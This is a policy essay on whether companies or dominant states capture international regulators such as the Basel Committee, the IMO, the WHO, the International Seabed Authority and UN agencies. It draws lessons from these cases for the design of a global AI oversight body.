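
### Lobbying through national capitals

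Companies still lobby national governments even though decisions have moved to Brussels, because those governments vote in the Council. The clearest case is the attempt by France, Germany and Italy to replace binding rules for AI models with codes of conduct. Mistral stood to benefit, and Cédric O had sought an exemption for it.

Companies used the same route for the Digital Omnibus. In August 2025 Google sent the German government a paper asking for limits on people's right to see the data companies hold about them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, Germany then pressed for such limits in Brussels. The Commission proposed some.

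The wording differed, however. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests that took disproportionate effort, while the Commission's version let them refuse requests from people who abused the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Germany and Google wanted a change in the same direction, but the texts don't show that Google wrote Germany's position.

Companies also approach whichever government holds the Council's rotating presidency, because it leads the negotiations between member states. Dot Europe, an association of large internet companies, wrote to the Danish government about using sensitive data for AI. Before Ireland's presidency in the second half of 2026, Meta told the Irish government in a paper that the Digital Omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a complete overhaul of Europe's digital rules.

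Companies can also seek help from the US government. In February 2025, Meta's Joel Kaplan said the company would ask President Trump for help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. But access to a government doesn't guarantee success. During Ireland's presidency, only months after Meta had sent its paper to the Irish government, the Council took the position that disappointed Swedish business.

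## How far has industry captured earlier global rule-making bodies?

Most global rule-making bodies have no elected parliament and much weaker courts than the European Union, so their records may be a better guide than the EU's to how a global AI overseer would fare. Critics have accused companies of capturing many of these bodies. The Carpenter and Moss test helps separate the stronger accusations from the weaker ones.

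### Standards bodies and the advantage of speaking early

Private organizations write many of the world's technical rules. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produce about 85% of international standards for manufactured goods, and the International Accounting Standards Board writes financial reporting rules for more than 100 countries. In *New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied all three, surveying more than 2,000 firms and holding over 200 interviews. They asked who wins when one body sets the global rule and the losers have no rival body to turn to.

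In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), a summary of their work in The Regulatory Review, Büthe and Mattli explain that the main factor was not a country's economic power but whether institutions at home told companies early what was on the international agenda and helped them agree on a single position. European standards bodies are organized in a hierarchy that does both. The United States has hundreds of competing standards developers, so American manufacturers often heard about a proposal late and disagreed about it in public. European interests therefore tended to prevail in product standards. American interests tended to prevail in accounting, where the United States had one strong national standard setter and Europe had many.

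A European company can win an argument about a product standard without any loss to the public, so this isn't evidence of capture. But it suggests that centralizing rules leaves inequalities between countries in place. A central AI body would probably favor developers from countries that prepare a common position early, and China's government may be better placed than the US government to organize one.

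Büthe and Mattli found that states played little part in these bodies, though they can play a larger one in a crisis. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, the accounting board skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses on them.

ISO and IEC have had a joint AI committee, known as SC 42, since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies. About 40 of them have full voting rights, with one vote each. Most of the experts who draft the texts work for companies, consultancies or universities, and their employers usually pay for their time. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and the first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei. Outside organizations with liaison status can comment but not vote.

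The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how a company should organize its management of AI risks. It sets no danger threshold above which the company must withhold a model. Large developers would probably like a standard of this kind, but ISO's older standards on quality and information security work the same way. ISO doesn't publish most working drafts or comments, so outsiders can't easily find out who asked for which clause.

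SC 42's parent committee has already handled one well-documented attempt to influence votes. In 2007 Microsoft wanted its document format, Office Open XML, to become an international standard. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee just before it voted, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part. Sweden's standards body cancelled the result, so the country's vote didn't count. The format failed in the first international ballot but passed in 2008, after changes to the text. The Swedish episode is good evidence of intent and effort, but it didn't decide the outcome.

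### Banks and the Basel Committee

Accusations of capture are especially common in banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and national supervisors to agree on how much capital banks must hold. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses, and banks usually prefer to hold less because this raises their return. Under the Basel II accord of 2004, large banks could use their own risk models to help calculate how much capital they needed.

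Lall (2009) uses theories of capture to explain why Basel II failed and treats the accord as an underlying cause of the financial crisis. The banks had a motive, had access to the Basel Committee and got much of what they wanted on internal models. But these facts don't show how much of the accord came from the banks' lobbying, since many supervisors also believed that the banks' models measured risk better than the old formulas.

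*Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young, 2012) drew on archives and interviews with people who helped produce the accord. It found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the committee but did not always influence it, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. An earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), compared international lobbying campaigns with national ones in five countries. It found several important cases of influence, but success depended heavily on whether businesses were in conflict with one another, and no single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed.

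Young's work is a strong reason not to treat access as proof of capture. It doesn't show that banks were powerless, and later evidence suggests they could also influence the committee through their national supervisors.

Evidence of industry influence comes from leaked records of what regulators from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan said in private. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) compares their positions with those of the banks. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a rule if its country's largest banks opposed it. Opposition from smaller banks made no difference, even in countries where they had a larger combined share of the market. The pattern was strongest among regulators who had once worked for large banks.

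The study also used about 2,000 speeches to see whether individual regulators changed their tone. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret, a senior German supervisor, called output floors "a reasonable approach". (An output floor limits how far a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own models.) A year later, he listed avoiding such a floor among Germany's negotiating aims.

Haselmann and colleagues think large banks' influence is the most likely explanation but accept that their evidence can't rule out others. For example, a supervisor might support a country's biggest bank because its failure would hurt the whole economy. The finding about smaller banks makes this alternative less convincing, though one very large bank can be more dangerous than many small ones with the same total business.

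The Basel Committee needs unanimity to adopt a rule, so one captured member can block a protective rule. The same requirement can be protective when members are deciding whether to allow a dangerous AI model onto the market. Haselmann and colleagues studied 30 Basel proposals and found that negotiators had weakened, delayed or dropped 11 of them. They found this was more likely when a proposal would hurt one country's largest banks more than another's.

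An AI body would face the same problem if its members had to agree unanimously on each safety standard, because any government with a leading developer could block a rule that developer disliked. A central body made up of national regulators therefore doesn't fully avoid the domestic pressures found in a network, since its members remain subject to them.

But banks did not always win. Commain (2022) notes that after the financial crisis, the committee made important concessions to the industry but also adopted demanding new tools that industry representatives strongly opposed. The final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, included an output floor despite the German objections.

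### Company employees on national delegations

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies run jointly, sets international food standards. Avery, Drake and Lang's *Cracking the Codex* (1993) counted everyone who attended its meetings between 1989 and 1991. Of 2,578 participants, 660 represented industry and 26 represented public-interest groups. Nestlé sent 38 people, more than most countries did. Many company representatives sat on national delegations, so they could help form a government's position as well as comment on it.

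The commission's closest votes were on drugs that make farm animals grow faster. It approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29 in 1995, and for ractopamine, a feed additive, by 69 votes to 67 in 2012. Drug makers and meat exporters wanted both results. For ractopamine, the expert advisers relied heavily on the manufacturer's studies. The only human trial had six volunteers, which the European Food Safety Authority had criticized as too few to establish a safe dose.

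Information capture is a plausible explanation for the ractopamine vote, but not the only one. Exporting countries such as the United States and Brazil had trade reasons to vote in favor whatever the companies did, and the EU and China had domestic reasons to vote against. The attendance figures are two decades older than the vote, so they can't show whether information capture affected it.

Company employees also sit on national delegations at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The research group InfluenceMap reported in 2017 that 31% of national delegations at a recent meeting of the IMO's environmental committee included direct business interests. International Registries, a company in Virginia, runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry and regularly represented the country at the IMO. Rising seas threaten the islands' survival, and in 2015 their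 foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to London to ask for limits on shipping emissions. By then, the registry's staff were used to speaking for the country.

Small countries have a legitimate reason to accept such help, because they often have no shipping specialists. Few governments have AI specialists to spare either, so a global AI body would probably attract similar offers. A developer that provided experts to ten small delegations could influence ten votes, and doing so might cost less than persuading one large government.

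The 1997 Kyoto Protocol left shipping emissions to the IMO, but the IMO's members did not agree on a target for reducing them until 2018. The delay suited many shipowners, but governments were also arguing about whether developing countries should have the same duties as rich ones. By 2025 the main shipowners' association supported a global charge on emissions, and pressure from the United States stalled the plan. Counting delegates shows that industry had a chance to influence the agency, but it can't explain a delay that had several causes.

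### Tobacco, pandemic flu and the World Health Organization

Tobacco companies had no seat at the World Health Organization (WHO) and tried to influence it mostly through other people. American lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of their own files. In 2000 an expert committee led by Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss public health official, drew on these files to report that executives had planned for years to cut the WHO's budget for tobacco control, turn other UN agencies against the WHO and persuade poorer countries that smoking was a rich country's concern.

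The tobacco companies often hid their role. They funded an association that spoke for tobacco farmers, and they paid supposedly independent experts. One consultant served on a committee of the WHO's regional office for the Americas while receiving money from the industry.

Tobacco companies also targeted a study of passive smoking by the WHO's cancer research agency. Ong and Glantz estimated in *The Lancet* in 2000 that the study cost between $1.5 million and $3 million over ten years. Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million in a single year to counter it. In Olson's terms, the company had far more reason to spend on the question than any smoker's family did.

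Zeltner's committee concluded that the companies had slowed and undermined tobacco control, though it could not measure by how much. The companies' intent and effort are beyond reasonable doubt, which is very unusual. But the WHO never came to serve the industry. In 2003 its members adopted a tobacco control treaty that requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. The case is probably best described as obstruction that worked for years and then failed.

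The claim about swine flu has held up much less well. The WHO declared the H1N1 outbreak a pandemic in June 2009, which activated some governments' vaccine contracts. The illness was milder than many had feared. In 2010 the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write earlier WHO guidance on pandemic flu had also received money from drug companies. The WHO was then still keeping the names of most of its emergency advisers secret.

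Cihon and colleagues cite this episode as an example of undue corporate influence. But an independent committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the WHO's decisions and reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision to declare a pandemic. The committee did criticize the WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret and disclosing their interests too late.

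The advisers' ties may have influenced the declaration, though there is no direct evidence that they did. But there was also a good medical reason for it, since a new virus was spreading in several regions and its severity was uncertain. Keeping the advisers' names secret made the decision look corrupt even if it was honest. An AI body that declares when a model has crossed a danger threshold would face the same suspicion if it hid its advisers' names.

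### The seabed regulator and The Metals Company

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) is probably the fullest test case, because its record includes alleged capture, a change of leadership and a company's attempt to get its mining approved elsewhere. A UN treaty gives the ISA control of mining on the seabed outside national waters. The ISA writes the rules, awards contracts and supervises the companies that hold them, each of which needs a member state to sponsor it. It has jurisdiction over about half the planet but only about 50 staff and a budget of about $10 million a year.

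Most of the allegations concern The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect metal-rich rocks from the Pacific floor. The New York Times' *Secret Data, Tiny Islands and a Quest for Treasure* (2022) reported that from 2007 the authority gave a forerunner of the company data on some of the most valuable areas, then set those areas aside for the company's later use. Staff said that some of the data was meant for developing countries. The forerunner got the data before it recruited Nauru and Tonga as sponsors.

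The Metals Company confirmed in a financial filing that it had relied on data from the International Seabed Authority. The authority denied ever sharing confidential data improperly. Michael Lodge, its legal counsel in 2007 and later its secretary-general, said the authority had published summaries of some data to attract interest in mining. The New York Times also found that members of the commission that reviews applications worked for mining contractors.

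Other evidence concerns the company's relationship with the secretariat. The Los Angeles Times article *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022) describes a 2018 promotional video in which Lodge appeared on the company's ship and spoke of the need for seabed minerals. In a 2017 email, the company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, told Lodge that keeping the new rules "out of the very public eye" would benefit everyone. In 2019, Barron addressed the authority's council from Nauru's seat. The authority said Lodge's contacts with contractors were proper, and the company said it had lobbied him on regulations only in public proceedings.

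Two former environmental officials, Sandor Mulsow and Stefan Bräger, told the newspaper that the secretariat favored mining over conservation. They had left the authority after disagreements, so they weren't neutral, but outside reviewers had raised similar concerns in 2016. Some contractors had collected only one biological sample for every 4,000 square miles. The authority's design also favored approval. Its council needed a two-thirds vote to block an exploration contract, and by 2022 it had never blocked one. The authority would also receive royalties once mining began.

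This relationship gave the company valuable exploration rights, but not permission to mine. In 2021 Nauru used a treaty clause that gave the authority two years to finish its mining rules, but the authority missed the July 2023 deadline. The evidence is strong that the company benefited from privileged information, but much weaker that it controlled the authority's most important decision.

The members then replaced Lodge in August 2024, electing Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian who had worked for her country's oil regulator, by 79 votes to 34. According to Marine Technology News' *ISA Elects Secretary General as Calls Grow to Pause Deep-Sea Mining*, Carvalho had said that no mining application should be approved before the rules were complete. Madison's argument works fairly well here, because a company could win over two small sponsors and perhaps a secretary-general, but not easily most of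 a large assembly in which each country had one vote.

The company turned to the United States, which has never joined the treaty and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine under that law, including in international waters. ASIL Insights (2025) notes that the administration appears to have added the passages on international waters after the company lobbied it. The company's American subsidiary soon applied for permits covering many of the areas in its ISA contracts.

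This is forum shopping under something close to a one-approval rule. The authority considers its permission necessary, and its members reaffirmed its exclusive mandate in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). But if the United States grants a permit and the company can find ships, a processing plant and buyers, the authority has no simple way to stop the mining.

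The ISA still had some influence, because the company wanted to keep its contracts. In July 2025 the ISA's council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. Two subsidiaries then took the ISA to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Nauruan subsidiary's application was dated 30 May 2026 (ITLOS 2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the two cases as the first contentious proceedings before the tribunal's seabed chamber.

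On 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber unanimously ordered the International Seabed Authority to follow due process, both in the inquiry and in deciding whether to extend the contract (*Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*). The chamber did not decide who was right. The authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026) said that the inquiry would continue.

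Later that month, the council extended the Nauruan subsidiary's exploration contract by five years because it had met the criteria for renewal. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) quotes Louisa Casson of Greenpeace, who called this a "dangerous precedent". The company could now keep its exclusive rights under the authority while seeking permission from the United States for the same areas. The record so far does not settle whether the extension was a sign of weakness or whether the regulator was obeying its own rules, as a court had recently told it to do.

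Dozens of countries objected to mining companies participating as observers in the International Seabed Authority's assembly, according to Executive Digest's *Países contestam participação de empresas na Autoridade dos Fundos Marinhos* (2026). The authority has not finished the mining rules it began drafting in 2014, and its council will not take them up again until March 2027.

The American application has moved faster. By September 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that handles these permits, had certified the exploration application, a step towards a license. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public should have seen (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*). In November the company said it expected decisions on both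 exploration and mining by mid-December (*The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, Marine Technology News, 2026).

The same could happen in AI, perhaps more easily. The Metals Company is Canadian and had to find a powerful government outside the treaty that was willing to help. If the United States or China stayed out of a central AI body, a developer based there that disliked the body's decision would need help only from its own government. Replacing a captured leader wouldn't solve this problem and might give a company more reason to leave.

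### Stronger and weaker cases

These cases differ greatly in how well anyone has shown that companies changed the outcome.

| Case | Evidence of intent and effort | Evidence that companies changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco and the WHO | Very strong, from company files | Strong for delay, though nobody could measure its length |
| The Metals Company and the ISA | Strong, from emails and internal documents | Strong for exploration sites, weak for mining rules |
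| Microsoft and ISO/IEC | Strong in Sweden | Weak, because Sweden's vote did not count |
| Banks and the Basel Committee | Strong, since they lobbied openly | Moderate, from leaked positions and statistics |
| Food and drug companies at Codex | Moderate, from attendance and the studies they supplied | Weak |
| Shipping companies at the IMO | Moderate, from seats on delegations | Weak |
| Drug companies and H1N1 | Weak, from advisers' financial ties | None that the later review could find |

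The ranking partly reflects how much investigators could see. The tobacco campaign was exposed when courts made the companies open their files, and the Basel positions when somebody leaked them. Without the lawsuits, the evidence against the tobacco companies might look no stronger today than the evidence against shipping companies. A company that captured an agency without ever facing a lawsuit or a leak would not appear in the table.

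There is also a bias in the other direction, because journalists and researchers tend to study agencies that already look suspicious. These cases therefore can't show what share of global bodies companies have captured. They also can't show whether networks resist capture better, because almost every case concerns a single global body and nobody has examined a matching set of networks with the same access to private files.

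## Can a dominant state capture an international agency?

Governments played a part in several of the company cases. The Metals Company turned to the US government when the seabed regulator disappointed it, and American pressure stalled a shipping charge that the main shipowners' association had come to support. A powerful state may also want to influence an agency for its own reasons. It can win the top post for one of its nationals, place its people on the staff, control the agency's money, or threaten other members and the agency's officials. Threats have probably done more to change agencies' decisions than control of the top posts, which gets most of the attention.

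### Winning the top post

The UN has 15 specialized agencies, which are self-governing organizations that work on subjects such as health, food and aviation. Many choose their heads by secret ballot, with one vote per member state. All members vote at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. At the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a committee nominates a candidate and the full membership confirms the choice.

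Other bodies give large states more control. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for UN Secretary-General. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes depend on financial contributions, and a European has always held the top post.

Where member states have equal votes, even the largest state has to win over dozens of other governments. China did this well for several years. From August 2019 to July 2021, Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's 15 specialized agencies: the FAO, the ITU, the aviation agency ICAO and the industrial development agency UNIDO. For most of that time, no other country had nationals heading more than one.

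| Election | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITU, 2014 | Houlin Zhao, China | 152 of 156 votes, unopposed |
| FAO, 2019 | Qu Dongyu, China | 108 votes, against 71 for a French and 12 for a Georgian candidate |
| WIPO nomination, 2020 | Daren Tang, Singapore | 55 votes, against 28 for a Chinese candidate |
| ITU, 2022 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States | 139 votes, against 25 for a Russian candidate |
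| ITU, 2026 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States | 164 of 173 votes, unopposed |

The FAO campaign attracted the most serious allegations. Early in 2019, China cancelled about $78 million of Cameroon's debt, and Cameroon's candidate withdrew soon afterwards. Diplomats also told journalists that China had threatened to restrict farm imports from South American countries that opposed Qu. The timing of the debt relief is suspicious but doesn't prove a bargain, since China has cancelled debts for many African countries. Qu's opponents were also divided, as the United States backed the Georgian candidate and the EU backed the French one. But the two candidates' combined 83 votes were still well short of Qu's total.

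The United States was better organized for the WIPO election the following year. American officials campaigned hard against the Chinese candidate, Wang Binying, arguing that a country they accused of stealing intellectual property should not run the agency that protects it. The winner, Daren Tang, came from Singapore, a small trading country that few governments had reason to fear. An AI agency would probably end up with a similar compromise candidate if Washington and Beijing each tried to block the other's nominee.

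Bogdan-Martin won a second term as ITU secretary-general by a near-unanimous vote at the agency's November 2026 conference in Doha (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*, 2026). The lower posts were more contested. The election for deputy went to a third round, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026), and an Estonian challenger defeated the Zimbabwean director of the development bureau.

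In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Fiona Alexander (2026), a former senior US official, welcomes the election results as leaving democratic nations in control of the agency. However, the new deputy comes from Bahrain, a monarchy. If four Chinese agency heads were evidence of Chinese capture, an American secretary-general with a friendly team should count as evidence of American capture. The size of the vote doesn't help determine whether capture occurred, because Zhao's unopposed victory in 2014 was even closer to unanimous.

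### What a new head can change

People often cite Taiwan's treatment by ICAO as proof that a Chinese head of an international agency serves Beijing. ICAO invited Taiwan to its 2013 assembly as a guest, but not to the next one in 2016, when Fang Liu of China was secretary-general. In early 2020, ICAO's Twitter account blocked people who argued that the agency should share its information about the new coronavirus with Taiwan.

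But Taiwan had also elected a president whom Beijing distrusted in 2016, and ICAO continued to exclude Taiwan after a Colombian replaced Liu in 2021. Margaret Chan, whom China had nominated, led the WHO from 2007 to 2017. During her tenure, Taiwan attended the WHO's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 and then lost its invitation. Beijing's position explains these changes much better than the nationality of the agency's head.

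The evidence from the ITU is similarly mixed. Under Zhao, the agency signed an agreement to cooperate with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of foreign infrastructure projects. In 2019 he also told reporters that there was no proof behind security fears about Huawei's equipment, which was valuable publicity for the Chinese company. However, the UN Development Programme had signed a Belt and Road agreement in 2016 under a New Zealander, Helen Clark. Agencies sought such agreements under leaders of any nationality because China had money to spend.

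An agency head's formal powers are also limited. At the ITU, member states vote on treaties and on the agency's mandate, and a council of 48 members controls its spending. A 12-member board interprets the rules on radio frequencies and settles disputes. Alexander notes that the United States and China won seats on both bodies in 2026, while Russia won none because many governments still reject its candidates over the invasion of Ukraine.

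An agency's head can, however, help their home country in less visible ways. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, having a national as head or deputy head increased a country's professional staff by about 4% a year. A country with 100 such staff would gain about four in the first year. Voluntary payments from the leader's home country also rose, which seems to explain part of the effect. The main effect of winning a top post may therefore be on who works at the agency ten years later.

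### Placing staff

The UN Charter requires the organization to hire mainly for efficiency, competence and integrity, but governments compete openly to place their citizens. The economists Paul Novosad and Eric Werker (2019) identified the nationality of the people in about 80 of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat, the organization's permanent staff, each year from 1947 to 2007. They divided each country's share of these posts by its share of the world's population.

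Small, rich democracies were the most overrepresented in senior posts, led by Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden had about 0.1% of the world's population and 4.3% of the senior posts. China averaged only 1% of the posts. The American share fell steeply from more than 30% in the early years, but the posts went mostly to American allies. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together held 47% of the posts in 2007, with 12% of the world's population.

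The number of embassies a country ran was the most reliable predictor of its success in winning senior posts. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. This suggests that patient diplomacy can win influence without military power. It doesn't show that Swedish officials served Sweden's interests, and other countries may have accepted these officials because they trusted them to be fair. However, Novosad and Werker's measures of neutrality did not predict success, which counts against that explanation.

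Four permanent members of the UN Security Council have each kept a UN department, although the General Assembly decided that, as a general rule, nobody should succeed a person of the same nationality in a senior post. *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, quotes that rule. France has long held peacekeeping, the United States political affairs and Russia counter-terrorism, while the United Kingdom has held humanitarian affairs, according to Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024).

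Iraq in the 1990s is the most relevant warning for AI. A UN commission, led by an Australian with an American deputy, was inspecting the country for banned weapons. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the inspectors' equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. Iraq had complained of spying for years, and the reports badly damaged the commission's reputation for independence. Inspectors of frontier AI would see data centers, security arrangements and perhaps unreleased models, so a government that placed a few loyal people among them could learn a great deal about its rivals without influencing any decisions.

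### Paying for an agency and overriding its rules

A large contributor can threaten to stop paying, but this has not always worked. In 2011 UNESCO's members voted 107 to 14 to admit Palestine, knowing that American law would then force the United States to stop paying its dues. The United States, which supplied 22% of the budget, did stop paying, and the loss hurt the agency for years.

Earmarked payments are more effective because they let a donor choose what an agency does without winning a vote. Most of the WHO's money in recent years has come from voluntary contributions. Donors tie much of it to particular programs, and they can often help choose the staff for the programs they fund. Morris, Rockafellow and Rose (2021) note that the size of China's economy largely determines its compulsory contributions, so its voluntary contributions better reflect its policy choices. An AI agency that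 paid for its testing laboratory with voluntary contributions would be open to the same donor influence.

The political scientist Randall Stone argued in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that international organizations run on two sets of rules. Formal rules apply most of the time and give smaller members a say, but informal understandings let the leading state take over when its important interests are at stake. Other members accept this because they want the leading state to stay and it usually holds back. A powerful state's influence therefore comes partly from how well it could manage outside the organization.

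Much of Stone's evidence comes from the IMF, where the United States has about 17% of the votes. That share understates American influence because the fund's management consults the US Treasury while preparing loans, before the board sees them. Using data on IMF programs from 1992 to 2002, Stone found that the fund usually acted with considerable independence, but that borrowers important to the United States could get easier terms when they were in trouble.

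The 1995 rescue of Mexico shows how informal control works. President Clinton announced a rescue package that included $17.8 billion from the IMF before the fund's board had approved it. The board agreed the next day, and several European directors abstained in protest. Lending to Mexico was arguably good policy, since a collapse could have spread, so the case is better evidence of American control than of harm to the public interest. Stone's work gives designers of an AI agency a reason to examine who prepares decisions and whom they consult, as well as the voting rules.

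### Removing officials

In 2002, the United States forced out José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, two years after its members had unanimously given him a second term. The US government accused him of mismanagement and of acting without consulting members. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent inspectors there and weakened the case for war.

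An American motion of no confidence failed in the agency's executive council in March. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, then called a special conference of all members. On 22 April, 48 countries voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions didn't count, so the United States easily got the two-thirds majority it needed, although fewer than half of the countries taking part voted for dismissal.

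In 2003 an international administrative tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded Bustani damages. The ruling came too late to protect him, and his successors knew what had happened. The case leaves little doubt that the agency's largest contributor tried to capture it. It is harder to show that the agency's later decisions departed from its mandate, although a head who can lose office for annoying that contributor has a clear reason to be careful.

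Three days before that vote, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had replaced its chair, Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had spoken strongly about the dangers of warming. In a February 2001 memo, an ExxonMobil lobbyist had asked the White House whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The US government later declined to renominate him and supported Rajendra Pachauri of India, who won by 76 votes to 49.

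The memo is good evidence that ExxonMobil tried to use a government to change an international body. It doesn't prove that the company caused the change of chair, because many developing countries wanted a chair from a developing country. ExxonMobil also gained little from the change. Under Pachauri, the panel concluded in its 2007 report that warming was unequivocal and that human emissions had very likely caused most of it. Hundreds of scientists write these reports and governments approve the summaries line by line, so a chair has limited control over them.

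More recently, the United States has threatened officials personally. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, which it has never joined, partly over arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped its services to the court, which later decided to move to European software. The sanctions failed in their most obvious aim, since the judges did not withdraw the warrants, but they showed how vulnerable an international body can be if it depends on one country's technology, as an AI agency almost certainly would.

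### The shipping vote and its aftermath

The clearest recent example of a state using threats concerns the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. In April 2025, its environmental committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with a charge on ships that exceeded emissions limits. The framework had the support of 63 states, with 16 voting against, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Formal adoption was due that October and needed a two-thirds majority.

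Support then weakened as the United States threatened trade measures and other retaliation against countries that backed the plan, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). Four days before the meeting opened, three members of the American cabinet listed possible penalties, including port fees, visa restrictions for ships' crews and sanctions on officials who sponsored such policies.

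Saudi Arabia proposed a motion to adjourn for a year, which needed only a simple majority. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Another 21 countries abstained, including Greece and Cyprus, which broke with most of the EU. The motion would have failed if four of the countries that supported it had voted against it.

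The plan initially survived the adjournment. According to gCaptain, it was still the only agreed basis for talks in spring 2026. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) found it largely intact in September, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. In November, a working group ended without an agreed text, and several delegations now argued that the relevant treaty did not allow mandatory payments. The IMO then used the day it had reserved for the adoption vote to extend its regular meeting (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)).

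That meeting ended on 4 December 2026 with a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces two sets of emissions targets with one for now, and leaves out the numbers. Shipping companies could also invest in green projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund. A group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option. The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

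The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez of Panama, defended the decision not to hold a vote. He said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His argument is reasonable, since a charge that large shipping nations refused to enforce might achieve little. But putting unity first also means that a determined minority can get much of what it wants by making unity impossible. Talks on the new text will resume in April 2027.

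This case comes closest so far to meeting the Carpenter and Moss test. In 2023 the members themselves had set a target of net-zero emissions by or around 2050, which serves as a standard of the public interest. Policy moved away from that target, and the United States openly worked for that result. The remaining doubt is whether American pressure caused the shift. Oil producers had their own reasons to object, and China, which had backed the plan in April, also voted for the adjournment, probably not because it feared American port fees. But the motion passed by only eight votes, so the threats could easily have decided the outcome.

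Washington achieved this without holding the top post, and after losing the April vote badly. Unlike a bribe, a threat costs money only when it fails and the state has to carry it out. A government can therefore threaten 50 countries for little more than it costs to threaten one, as long as most of them give way. If most refuse, punishing them all becomes expensive, so countries are safer when they resist together.

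### An AI agency with two dominant members

Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so both governments would have unusual advantages in capturing a central AI body. Many of the specialists it needed would be their citizens, and it would probably rent computing power from their companies. The United States could also threaten to withhold export licenses for advanced chips from countries that voted against it, and many governments would take that more seriously than a threat of port fees.

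Either state could weaken the agency by leaving. An aviation agency can function without one large member because planes from that country still need to land elsewhere. An AI agency that lost access to American laboratories would have much less to oversee. By Stone's reasoning, the other members would concede a great deal to keep both states in the agency, whatever the voting rules.

Rivalry between the two states would offer some protection against capture. Neither would want inspectors who secretly worked for the other, or a licensing office that blocked only its own companies. But both might prefer short inspections, narrow definitions and high thresholds.

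Costa Lima and colleagues found that centralization reduces capture when lobbies want similar things. This offers little reassurance about two states with shared preferences, because those states can withdraw and take the regulated industry with them, which no lobby in the model can do.

The United States doesn't always get its way on AI at the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI over strong American objections, as LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. But the panel only assesses research, and Washington would have much more reason to threaten a body that could delay an American model.

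### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

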